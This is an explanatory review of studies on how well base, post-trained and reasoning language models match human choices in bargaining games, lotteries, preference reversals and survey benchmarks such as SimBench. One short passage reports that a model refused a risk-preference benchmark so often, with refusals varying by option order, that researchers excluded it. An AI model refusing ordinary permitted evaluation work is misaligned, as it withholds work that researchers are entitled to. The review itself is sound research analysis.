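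The ratio also depends on the prompt format. The main comparison gave base models plain text and gave post-trained models their usual chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Base models still won when both versions received the same format, by 5.0 to 1 with plain text and 5.3 to 1 with the chat template, so format accounts for only part of their advantage.

Alibaba's Qwen family supplies 32 of the 120 pairs, but the result doesn't depend on it. Base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families: 82 to 15 in Qwen, 28 to 2 in Gemma, 21 to 6 in Falcon, 17 to 0 in Llama, 16 to 3 in OLMo, 8 to 4 in DeepSeek and 5 to 3 in SmolLM. The last two were closer but had few comparisons. The family counts include 33 post-trained wins, while the overall total includes only 22, so they can't come from exactly the same set of comparisons.

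Shapira and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the overall count. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but they all use the same human decisions, and many of the models are closely related. The evidence is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests, though still strong.

A win count also doesn't show how much better the winner was. In the repeated matrix games, Qwen3-14B's correlation was 0.45 before post-training and 0.44 after, while Llama 3 8B's fell from 0.42 to −0.21. Each counts as one win for the base model. The median gap was large in bargaining and negotiation but small in the matrix games, and it grew with model size.

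| Game | Median base advantage, under 3 billion parameters | Median base advantage, 14 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Negotiation | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Repeated matrix games | 0.04 | 0.11 |

All the models are open-weight, because developers of closed models don't usually release base versions. The size trend does not suggest that the gap would disappear in larger models, but the largest model tested has 72 billion parameters.

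### Ten usable prompts out of fourteen

Changing the labels reversed most of Llama 2 7B's preferences on the Moral Machine. Shapira and colleagues tested whether rewording prompts would also reverse the ranking of base and post-trained models. They tried 14 prompt formulations, including the standard one, on bargaining and negotiation. Persuasion yielded no usable pairs under the new wordings.

Ten formulations of the prompt worked. Some asked the model to predict what a participant had decided, or to answer as an outside observer. Others gave it a persona, such as a novice, an expert in behavioural economics, someone who values fairness or someone out for personal gain. One reversed the order of "accept" and "reject". Base models won 959 of the 1,003 comparisons, and between 92 and 98 percent under each formulation. The total is weaker evidence than it seems, because it mostly consists of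 about a hundred comparisons repeated ten times.

The other four formulations left too few usable pairs. Two replaced the structured ending with ordinary words, "The decision is:" or "Answer:", and the base models put very little probability on the answer tokens. The third shortened the ending further, and the fourth removed the dialogue and kept only the numbers. Even among the ten formulations that left enough pairs, reversing the answer order cut the usable comparisons from 106 to 62.

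So the ranking of base and post-trained models can stay the same when the prompt is reworded, even though some prompts make the ranking impossible to measure. A researcher who had tried only the natural-language endings might have concluded that base models can't do the task. A stable ranking also shows only limited consistency, because both versions' correlations could fall sharply under a new prompt without changing which one is ahead.

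If post-trained models did worse only because they answered with what they would do themselves, asking them to predict a participant's choice should have helped. In the persona results, base models still won 105 to 3 under that wording, so this is probably not the only cause.

### Choices without a history

The order reversed on one-shot matrix games, where post-trained models won 57 to 14 overall and led on every type of game. Their smallest leads, 48 to 23, were in Chicken, where each player wants the other to back down, and in a coordination game called Hero. For all the matrix games, the researchers correlated each model's predictions with the human choice share for each game instead of with single decisions. Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues collected the data, which cover about 93,000 human decisions on 2,416 games of 12 types.

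This result needs some caution because none of the one-shot correlations that the study lists pair by pair is above 0.16. If those figures are right, the 0.3 filter would have removed every pair, so the count of 57 to 14 must come from different numbers.

*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) used 1,000 pairs of gambles, whose payoffs and probabilities a language model had described in words instead of numbers. About 31 people chose between the gambles in each pair. Each participant made five choices, and their bonus depended on how the chosen gambles turned out. When base and post-trained versions of the same models were compared, the post-trained version better predicted the share of people who chose each gamble in 62 model pairs, and the base version did in 28.

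| Pair | Bargaining: base / post-trained | Repeated matrix games: base / post-trained | Lotteries: base / post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.45 / −0.22 | 0.42 / −0.21 | 0.24 / 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 / −0.03 | 0.41 / −0.15 | 0.19 / 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42 / 0.08 | 0.47 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39 / 0.04 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.79 / 0.75 |

The correlations in the table show that the same post-training can help a lot on one task and hurt a lot on another. After post-training, Llama 3 8B went from barely predicting the lottery choices to predicting them well, but its bargaining predictions went from useful to negatively correlated with human choices. The two Llama releases differ widely on the Moral Machine but have similar correlations on all three tasks here, and the correlations for their base versions are nearly identical.

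The lottery reversal did not hold in every model family. Most of the 28 base wins came from Qwen. Among Qwen pairs in which at least one version reached a correlation of 0.3, the base version was ahead in 19, behind in seven and tied to two decimals in three. In Gemma, the post-trained version was ahead in all nine such pairs. Many of the Qwen base models already had correlations above 0.7, so post-training had less room to improve them.

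The result also reversed in the first round of the multi-round games. Before there was any history, post-trained models matched human choices better than base models in all three GLEE games.

| Game | Round 1: base / post-trained wins | Later rounds: base / post-trained wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 / 61 | 82 / 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 / 39 | 56 / 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 / 30 | 31 / 8 |

Only the first-round lead in bargaining is larger than chance could easily produce. In the other two games, it is safer to say that base models had no advantage in the first round and a large one afterwards. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, post-trained models led 20 to 12 over the first three rounds, which could be chance, and base models led 93 to 23 over the next four.

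### Approved behaviour and actual behaviour

Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing normative theories, which describe how people should choose, from descriptive theories, which describe how they do choose. Post-training rewards answers that human raters approve of, and raters tend to approve of cooperation and fairness. Over repeated rounds, real players also bluff and retaliate. A model trained towards approved behaviour would predict people well when they follow the norm and badly when they don't.

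One piece of evidence comes from the one-shot games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Human choice shares had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium predictions, compared with an average of 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for base models' predictions. The researchers argue that post-training can't simply have damaged the models' general abilities, because then the post-trained models would have done worse everywhere.

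In this account, however, "normative" can mean either what raters approve of or what game theory prescribes. Raters may approve of cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the equilibrium of the one-shot game is to defect. Post-trained models also won on that type of game, by 57 to 14, and a move towards approval and a move towards equilibrium can't both explain that result. The problem with the lotteries is that the descriptions leave out the numbers. In one lottery, option A pays 1 for certain, and option B pays 5 with a probability of 0.23 and 2 otherwise, so B is better whatever happens. The descriptions say only that A is consistent but offers no surprisingly high reward, and that B suits risk-takers who want a larger gain, so a cautious person could sensibly choose A. As Marantz and Plonsky point out, almost any choice can count as rational in this format, so there is no obvious norm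 for post-training to have moved the models towards. It is at least as plausible that post-training made the models better at understanding the descriptions.

Shapira and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of how training on approval could distort predictions. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives to answer x, and let r(x) be the reward for that answer. A common form of preference training looks for a new distribution π that maximises

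Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, and β sets how heavily the training penalises moving away from it. The probabilities must still add up to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, which means that r(x) − β log[π(x)/π₀(x)] has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

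π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Training on the reward therefore multiplies the base model's odds between two answers by exp(reward gap/β). Suppose the base model is split 60–40, like the people it is predicting, and the 60 percent answer has a reward advantage of 2.5β. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^2.5, or about 18.3, which is a split of roughly 95–5. If the reward favours the 40 percent answer by the same amount, that answer rises to 89 percent. A modest preference among raters can become near-certainty in the model. This harms predictions most on questions that divide people and least where they already agree.

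The formula describes the end point of an idealised training process. Actual training may stop before that point, and it usually includes a stage of imitating example answers, which this objective doesn't cover.

Sharpening alone also can't account for the results in the games. Suppose the base model predicts acceptance 40 percent of the time after one history and 60 percent after another. If the reward is 2.5β higher for acceptance in both cases, the predictions become 89 and 95 percent, which are far too high but still in the right order, so the correlation stays positive. The order changes only if the reward depends on the history. For example, if acceptance has a 2.5β advantage after the first history and none after the second, the predictions become 89 and 60 percent, reversing their order.

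That could happen if raters favour forgiving an opponent in exactly the situations where people retaliate. Llama 3 70B's correlation in bargaining went from 0.35 before post-training to −0.36 after it, so post-training must have done something more selective than make the model overconfident in general. The approval account could explain the change, but the study didn't measure the rewards, so this remains a conjecture.

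### Learning from earlier moves

Post-training may also make models worse at adjusting to information in the prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gave models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families a series of examples from one source, such as one person's survey answers, and asked them to predict the next one. Post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. Post-training improved performance more often than it reduced it on ordinary tests of ability, which also came with examples.

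Much of the decline in predictive performance after post-training came from overconfidence. When Gemma 3 12B predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, its accuracy fell only from 42.1 to 40.4 percent after post-training, but its average loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, rose from 1.50 to 4.10.

A game history is also a series of examples from one source, showing how this buyer has responded to this seller so far. If base models make better use of such examples, they should have no advantage in the first round and gain one as the history grows, which is what Shapira and colleagues found. This explanation doesn't require raters to disapprove of retaliation. One version of the persuasion game could have helped to separate the two explanations, because its buyers saw summary statistics instead of the full history, but no pair passed the filters in that version.

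A much larger dataset gives some support to the role of history. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled Psych-201, which contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted people better than post-trained models did in almost every comparison, and were ahead in every domain, including economic games and risky choices. This seems at first to contradict the reversals on one-shot games and lotteries.

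The prompts may explain the difference. Each Psych-201 prompt is a transcript of one person's whole session, so a model predicting someone's twentieth gamble can use that person's previous nineteen. The lottery prompts in the 120-pair study contained a single choice. If this explanation is right, either version could be better at predicting choices between gambles, depending on how much of a person's earlier behaviour the prompt includes. None of these studies tested this directly, for example by presenting the same lotteries with and without a person's earlier choices.

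The two studies also use different measures. Binz and colleagues scored the probability that a model gave to each human response, which penalises overconfidence more directly than correlation does. They also checked accuracy, which should not fall if a model only becomes more confident in the same answers. It did fall, so overconfidence does not fully explain their result.

On average, instruction-tuned models were worse than their base versions by only 0.11 standard deviations and reasoning models by only 0.14. One side can win nearly every comparison by a small margin, which is another reason not to treat the 213 to 22 count as a measure of the gap's size. However, the gap has grown in newer releases. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

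Further training doesn't have to reduce agreement with human choices. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur, a model trained on people's responses in earlier psychology experiments, predicted behaviour in new tasks better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on varied human answers and other data with many valid outputs. On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training data, the resulting models had a lower loss than the base versions in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy, however, was usually about the same.

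## Reasoning and conversational models choosing between gambles

Developers can post-train the same base model in different ways, and a model's post-training can affect its choices more than its family does. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models and 360 people in the United States choose between gambles. The models formed two clusters, reasoning models and conversational models, and each included models from several developers. Neither cluster agreed closely with people.

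### Three pairs of gambles

All the questions came from three pairs of options. An option's expected payoff is the average amount it would pay over many repetitions, calculated by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected payoff: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 / 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 / 3,500 |
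| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 / 0.80 |

Someone who cared only about expected payoff would choose A, A and B. The study also turned each pair into losses, such as an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000 against a certain loss of 3,500. The same person would then choose B, B and A. Ge and colleagues compared the models with this hypothetical person as well as with the human participants.

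They varied the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. Some questions stated the odds, and others showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from those odds. Each model got 324 questions, ten times each, and 288 of those questions used histories. Six of the 20 models were intermediate training stages of Olmo 3, so the study covers fewer than 20 independent models.

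### Two clusters

The seven closed or large commercial models formed two clusters, a reasoning cluster (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and a conversational cluster (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Correlations between the models' choice shares across questions were above 0.8 within a cluster and typically 0.6 or lower between clusters, so GPT-5.1 chose more like DeepSeek-R1 than like GPT-4.1.

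| Compared with | Reasoning models | Conversational models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | 0.86 to 1 | below 0.5 | 0.14 |

Of these seven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people, at only 0.42. Reasoning models matched people less closely than conversational models did.

That result depends largely on the human figure of 0.14. A model that always maximised expected payoff would have a correlation of exactly 0.14 with people, however capable it was. Ge and colleagues say the low figure probably reflects their choice of gambles, which emphasise how people depart from maximisation. On gambles where people usually take the higher expected payoff, the same model would agree with people much more. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) may be an example. It compared GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini with people on several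 series of lottery choices. Both models were more risk-averse than people, but o1-mini was closer to them.

Three pairs are also too few to show that a model maximises expected payoff. Simply choosing the larger prize or the smaller loss would give the same answer as maximising expected payoff on four of the six questions with stated odds. The clusters persisted when the researchers resampled the models' answers, and when they changed the opening words of the prompt for eight of the models. Neither check shows whether other gambles would produce the same clusters.

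### Siblings in different clusters

The open models allow a closer comparison because some families include both types at the same size. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell in the conversational cluster, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, its mathematics version, fell in the reasoning cluster. The two types of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B split the same way.

Ge and colleagues fitted a model of choice with a decisiveness parameter, which measures how reliably the chooser takes the option it values more. A value near zero means choosing almost at random, and the highest value they allowed was 1,000.

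| Model | Stated odds: decisiveness for gains / losses | Histories: gains / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 / 403 | 7 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 / 0.01 | 17 / 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 / 1,000 | 668 / 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |

The exact values are unreliable, but the differences between reasoning and conversational versions of the same model are large. When the odds were stated, every reasoning version was far more decisive than its conversational counterpart. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5 lost most of its decisiveness when it had to work from histories instead.

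The researchers conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is probably the key difference, but the Olmo models suggest a slightly different explanation. The Allen Institute for AI trained the conversational Olmo model starting from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version. That checkpoint already behaved like a payoff maximiser when the odds were stated, but the conversational model did not. Earlier reasoning training is therefore not enough to make a model maximise payoffs. The difference may depend on whether the finished model still works through the problem before it answers, which the study didn't test separately.

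Reasoning models were usually a little less human-like than their conversational counterparts, though Olmo-3-7B-Think was slightly more human-like. Larger models tended to match both people and the payoff maximiser more closely than smaller ones did.

### Why people looked stable

Reversing the order of the options changed the conversational models' choices considerably but barely affected the commercial reasoning models. Conversational models were also much more sensitive to whether a question was about gains or losses. People were closer to the reasoning models on both tests, even though the two groups made very different choices.

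The way the study measures stability explains much of this. A chooser counts as perfectly stable across frames if its preference reverses exactly when gains become losses. Suppose 20 percent of people take the gamble in pair 2 when it offers gains, and 80 percent take it when it threatens losses. The score is

1 − |0.20 − (1 − 0.80)| = 1

A payoff maximiser always takes the gamble for gains and never for losses, so it also scores 1. The two are equally stable but make opposite choices. In this example, most people pick the option with the lower expected payoff in both frames, which fits the classic pattern of avoiding risk to secure a large gain and accepting it to escape a large loss.

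The stability score is also 1 if half of people choose the gamble in each frame. People in the study were less decisive than the models, and pooling the answers of 360 people hides individuals whose answers changed in opposite directions. A conversational model that always picked the first option would score zero for stability under reordering. If one person in ten did the same and the rest split evenly in either order, the human score would still be 0.90.

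### Explanations after the choice

Asking for one sentence of explanation moved most models closer to the payoff maximiser, and asking for mathematics often moved them back. Both requests, however, moved Claude Haiku 4.5 away from the maximiser. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct barely changed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro changed in the same way as the conversational models. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed only when the prompt asked for mathematics.

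The prompt's wording may help explain why mathematics made choices less rational. It asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, which invites a model to give the letter first. If a conversational model does so, any calculation it writes comes too late to affect the choice. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it. They also didn't collect every type of explanation from people, so the study can't show whether explanations affect people and models alike.

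### The description–history gap

Psychologists have long known that people can choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. Ge and colleagues tested a simpler version of learning from experience, in which the model reads a list of past outcomes without making any choices along the way. They call the resulting change in choices the description–history gap.

When histories replaced stated odds, every commercial model's choices became less like the payoff maximiser's and more like people's. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed only slightly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more. The conversational models changed substantially and ended up close to one another. Shorter histories had a larger effect on the conversational models, so the amount of text is unlikely to have caused the change.

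Open reasoning models also had large gaps between the two formats, so the claim that reasoning models behave similarly in both applies mainly to commercial ones. Open reasoning models were still closer to the maximiser than open conversational models were.

People moved in the other direction, becoming more like the payoff maximiser. The reasoning models had changed little, so this shift in people probably explains why those models were more similar to people with histories.

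The researchers found the human shift somewhat surprising, but random sampling could explain part of it. In pair 1, the expected payoffs differ by only 0.36, but the averages of two random histories of 20 payoffs would typically differ by about 12, with either option ahead. A near-tie in expected payoff can therefore look like an obvious difference in a history. In pair 3, about one history in eight would not include the prize with a 10 percent chance. A history can therefore differ noticeably from a statement of the odds in content as well as format.

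### Parameters that change with the formula

Ge and colleagues also fitted versions of prospect theory, a theory of how people choose under risk that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. It replaces money with subjective value and probabilities with decision weights. In the study's formulas, a gain of x has the value x^σ, and a probability p has the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

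When σ and γ both equal 1, the formulas reduce to expected payoff. A lower σ means extra money adds less and less value, which makes a chooser more cautious about gains. A lower γ gives small probabilities more weight. β sets how decisive the chooser is, and the standard version also includes λ, which makes losses count for more than gains.

The first version of Ge and colleagues' study, from February 2026, used this standard formula, and people looked completely different from every model. The main analysis in the July version instead used separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses, and most of the difference in σ and γ disappeared.

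| Fit to choices with stated odds | σ | γ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard version | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| People, separate decisiveness | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.1, standard version | 1.33 | 1.16 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.1, separate decisiveness | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.001 |

The two fits match the human data equally well. The first suggests that people are extremely cautious and severely distort probabilities. The second suggests that they value money and weigh probabilities almost exactly as GPT-5.1 does but are less decisive, especially about losses.

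For these gambles, the two versions are almost the same formula. No option mixes gains and losses, so λ only multiplies β in the loss questions. The standard version becomes the other one if decisiveness is set to β for gains and λβ for losses, apart from the limits on permitted values. Such different estimates therefore mean that the questions don't determine the parameters precisely. In the published fit, the 95 percent interval for people's σ runs from 0.32 to 3.59, which includes both strong caution and strong risk-seeking. GPT-5.1's interval, 1.28 to 1.35, doesn't contain its estimate of 0.87. When a model makes the same choice every time, any parameters that rank the options in that order fit about equally well.

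The direct comparisons of choices are much better evidence than these parameters. They show that people and reasoning models choose differently, but three pairs of gambles aren't enough to tell whether the difference comes from attitudes to risk, distorted probabilities or inconsistency.

### Models expect people to be rational

A model that maximises payoff could still predict people's choices well if it accounted for the fact that they choose differently. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 9,831 gambles, each answered by at least 15 people, from a large collection of human choices. The models date from 2024, but the dataset is far broader than three pairs.

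The researchers asked models to predict one person's choice, to predict the share of people choosing each option, and to choose for themselves. They asked for an answer either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. These are the rank correlations for predictions of individual choices:

| Model | With people: direct / reasoned | With payoff maximiser: direct / reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 / 0.46 | 0.18 / 0.57 |
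| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 / 0.62 | 0.34 / 0.80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 / 0.61 | 0.28 / 0.94 |

People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the payoff maximiser's. With reasoning, all four models predicted that people would be more rational than that. GPT-4o's choices for itself correlated with the maximiser's at 0.90, almost as closely as its predictions of other people's choices did, so asking it what others would do made little difference.

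Reasoning still improved the correlation with people in every row. Direct answers were noisy, and some of GPT-4-Turbo's seemed unaffected by the probabilities. Calculating expected payoffs is a reasonable starting point for predicting people's choices on this broad set of gambles, but not on gambles selected to show where people depart from that calculation.

However, reasoning made the errors larger for three of the models. Llama 3 70B's mean squared error rose from 0.114 to 0.163. Its reasoned answers hardly varied between runs, so it predicted that nearly everyone would choose the same gamble, even where people were split. GPT-4o's error fell, but the researchers had sampled only one direct answer from it per problem, so its direct predictions also had everyone choosing the same gamble.

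People make a similar mistake about one another. In an earlier experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues, participants ranked 47 choices between groups of items by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Their inferences closely matched those of a statistical model that assumes people choose nearly rationally. When GPT-4o reasoned before ranking the choices, with sweets as the items, its rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this shared assumption could explain why a model's choices seem human to readers even when they don't match what people do. When they asked GPT-4o to predict how monkeys would choose between the gambles, its predictions were less rational and closer to the human choices.

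### Newer models and expected value

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested newer models without a human comparison group. Their results therefore show how close models come to maximising payoffs, not how well they agree with people. In one experiment, models chose between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers estimated the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble. A payoff maximiser that took the sure amount in a tie would switch at about 9.5, midway between 9 and 10.

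Among the full-size OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The newest ones behaved like payoff maximisers even though the researchers had not enabled their extended reasoning modes. In early generations, prompting models to reason before answering had brought their choices closer to maximisation. The divide between reasoning and conversational models may therefore be narrowing as developers build similar habits into models' ordinary answers.

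*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. GPT-5.2 took a gamble in 99 percent of cases when its expected value was higher than the sure option's and in 3 percent when it was lower. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 83 and 54 percent.

Claude Opus 5 didn't fit the trend. Reversing the order of the options moved its switching point by 0.95 tokens, and showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. Neither change moved the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. The researchers had to exclude Opus 5.5, the successor to Claude Opus 5, because it refused so often. On a question about an AI system's autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option did.

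Even the stable models didn't always maximise expected payoff. One gamble offered equal chances of receiving half or one and a half times a given sum. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the sum was $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8 percent of the expected payoff for certainty. The share Claude Sonnet 5 would give up rose from 10 to 24 percent over the same range. People also tend to become more cautious as stakes rise, so these models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data, though post-training that encourages caution could have the same effect.

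Older models usually calculated correctly which option had the higher expected value, even when they chose the other one. Mikaelson and colleagues examined the written explanations for these lower-value choices. For most models, at least 93 percent of the explanations stated an expected value, and it was rarely wrong. The older models more often gave the details of the story more weight than the expected value. Among explanations for payoff-maximising choices, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. If written explanations reflect how the models choose, the shift toward maximising payoffs happened more because newer models act on the expected value more readily than because their arithmetic is better.

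Reasoning moves models away from people on some tasks, but not all. Guiomar and Torre (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had people and models gather evidence before making a decision, and found that extended reasoning made models more human-like in how they accumulated evidence and turned beliefs into choices.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

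People often choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other, which a consistent payoff maximiser should not do. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes the usual experiment, in which people compare a high chance of a moderate prize with a low chance of a large one. For example, an 80 percent chance of $10 and a 20 percent chance of $40 both have an expected payoff of $8. Someone who chooses the safer gamble but puts a higher price on the riskier one has shown a preference reversal.

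In a preregistered experiment in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 did the same thing. The experiment used 28 pairs of this kind and eight pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, with 25,920 separate calls to the models in total. Each model chose between the gambles in a pair and, in separate sessions, named a selling price for each gamble. The prompts gave probabilities as decimals, as fractions in a bulleted list, or as decimals with wording that treated the model as owning the gambles.

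Let c be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and v the probability that the model prices it higher. The inconsistency rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

If a model chooses the safer gamble 90 percent of the time but prices it higher only 40 percent of the time, the rate is 0.54 + 0.04, or 58 percent. Random variation could account for some of that. But even the most favourable pairing of choices and prices would leave 50 percent inconsistent, the gap between c and v. In the decimal format, which was the primary one, the four models averaged:

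| Measure | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose safer, priced riskier higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose riskier, priced safer higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Minimum that noise can't explain | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The models' inconsistency was mostly in the classic human direction. Choosing by coin flip would also produce a total of about 50 percent, but split evenly between the two directions. The models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles in general. More reasoning reduced total inconsistency for all four models, most for Claude and least for GPT-5.5. Similarly, Tak and colleagues found that models violated the basic axioms of rational choice less often when they used more reasoning tokens, as described in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026).

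However, the scoring may exaggerate the remaining inconsistency. It counts prices within 25 cents of each other as tied and splits ties evenly. A model that priced two equally valuable gambles the same and always chose the safer one would therefore get an inconsistency rate of 50 percent, all of it in the classic direction, even though its answers would not be irrational. Some of the 28 pairs had nearly equal expected payoffs, so part of the 30.7 percent could come from such ties.

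*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found a similar problem outside gambles. Six models judged flights, apartments and hotels with listed prices, and their judgments were persistently inconsistent, particularly between different types of question. A model's agreement with people on choices is therefore weak evidence about the prices it would set for the same options.

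## Forty-five models averaged over twenty human datasets

The Moral Machine, the economic games and the gambles each tested one kind of question, so some of their irregular results could come from quirks of those questions. Averaging over many tasks should reduce the effect of such quirks. SimBench, Hu and colleagues' benchmark, scores 45 models on 20 datasets, and the average score tends to rise with model size. But there are large exceptions, and the same model can do well on one dataset and worse than a uniform guess on another.

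### Twenty datasets in one format

Participants in the datasets choose what they would do, describe themselves, judge something (such as how funny a joke is) or answer a factual question. They come from more than 130 countries. Hu and colleagues accepted only datasets with many participants, self-contained questions, fixed answer options and a licence that allows redistribution. The licence requirement ruled out some well-known sources, including the General Social Survey.

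They rewrote every question as a multiple-choice item in English and calculated the share of people who chose each answer, for everyone in a dataset and for groups such as women in Slovakia. This produced almost 11 million combinations of question and group, from which they drew two smaller test sets, or splits.

SimBenchPop has 7,167 test cases from all 20 datasets, with at most 500 from each. Each case is about a dataset's whole population, such as American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. SimBenchGrouped has 6,343 test cases from five large surveys, and each case is about one demographic group, such as people aged 30 to 49. It uses the questions on which the groups differed most.

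Surveys of opinions and circumstances make up 9,828 of the 13,510 test cases (73 percent), while gambles and moral dilemmas make up 1,015 (less than 8 percent). The overall average therefore mostly measures how well models forecast survey answers.

For base models, the researchers read the token probabilities of the answer letters. For post-trained models, they asked the model what percentage of the group would choose each option. When they tried both methods on several post-trained models, the stated percentages did much better every time, and token probabilities often scored far below zero. Because the methods differ, any comparison between a base model and its post-trained version reflects the change in elicitation method as well as the training.

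### Size helps, with exceptions

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 40.80 out of 100. Its average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for a uniform guess. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed with about 34.5. Thirty-four of the 45 models scored below 20. Ten of those, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer, scored below zero, which is worse than a uniform guess.

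The models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the ranking doesn't cover current ones. The top score was still 40.80 when Hu and colleagues presented the benchmark at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

| Family | Scores by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 8B: −0.15; 70B: 16.56; 405B: 28.40 |
| Qwen2.5, post-trained | 3B: −12.04; 7B: 6.36; 14B: 20.75; 32B: 23.76; 72B: 27.61 |
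| Gemma 3, post-trained | 4B: −1.91; 12B: 18.62; 27B: 18.33 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 3B: 8.84; 7B: 8.75; 14B: 11.92; 32B: 12.27; 72B: 13.34 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 8B: 4.12; 70B: 1.21 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that multiplying a model's size by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time. The post-trained Llama models fit this well, gaining 16 to 18 points per tenfold increase. The fit is poor for the post-trained Qwen models, where doubling the size from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 14 points but the next fivefold increase added only seven. Base models gained much less from size, and the larger Llama base model scored below the smaller one.

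Training stages produced bigger jumps than size did. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo 2 models after each stage of post-training: imitation of example answers, training on preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

| OLMo 2 | Base | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13B | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
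| 32B | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

Preference training raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 30 points and lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's by eight. The elicitation method was the same before and after that stage, so it can't explain the difference. One possible cause is that the smaller models are bad at writing sensible percentages, whatever they have learned about people, though all of them produced answers in the required format.

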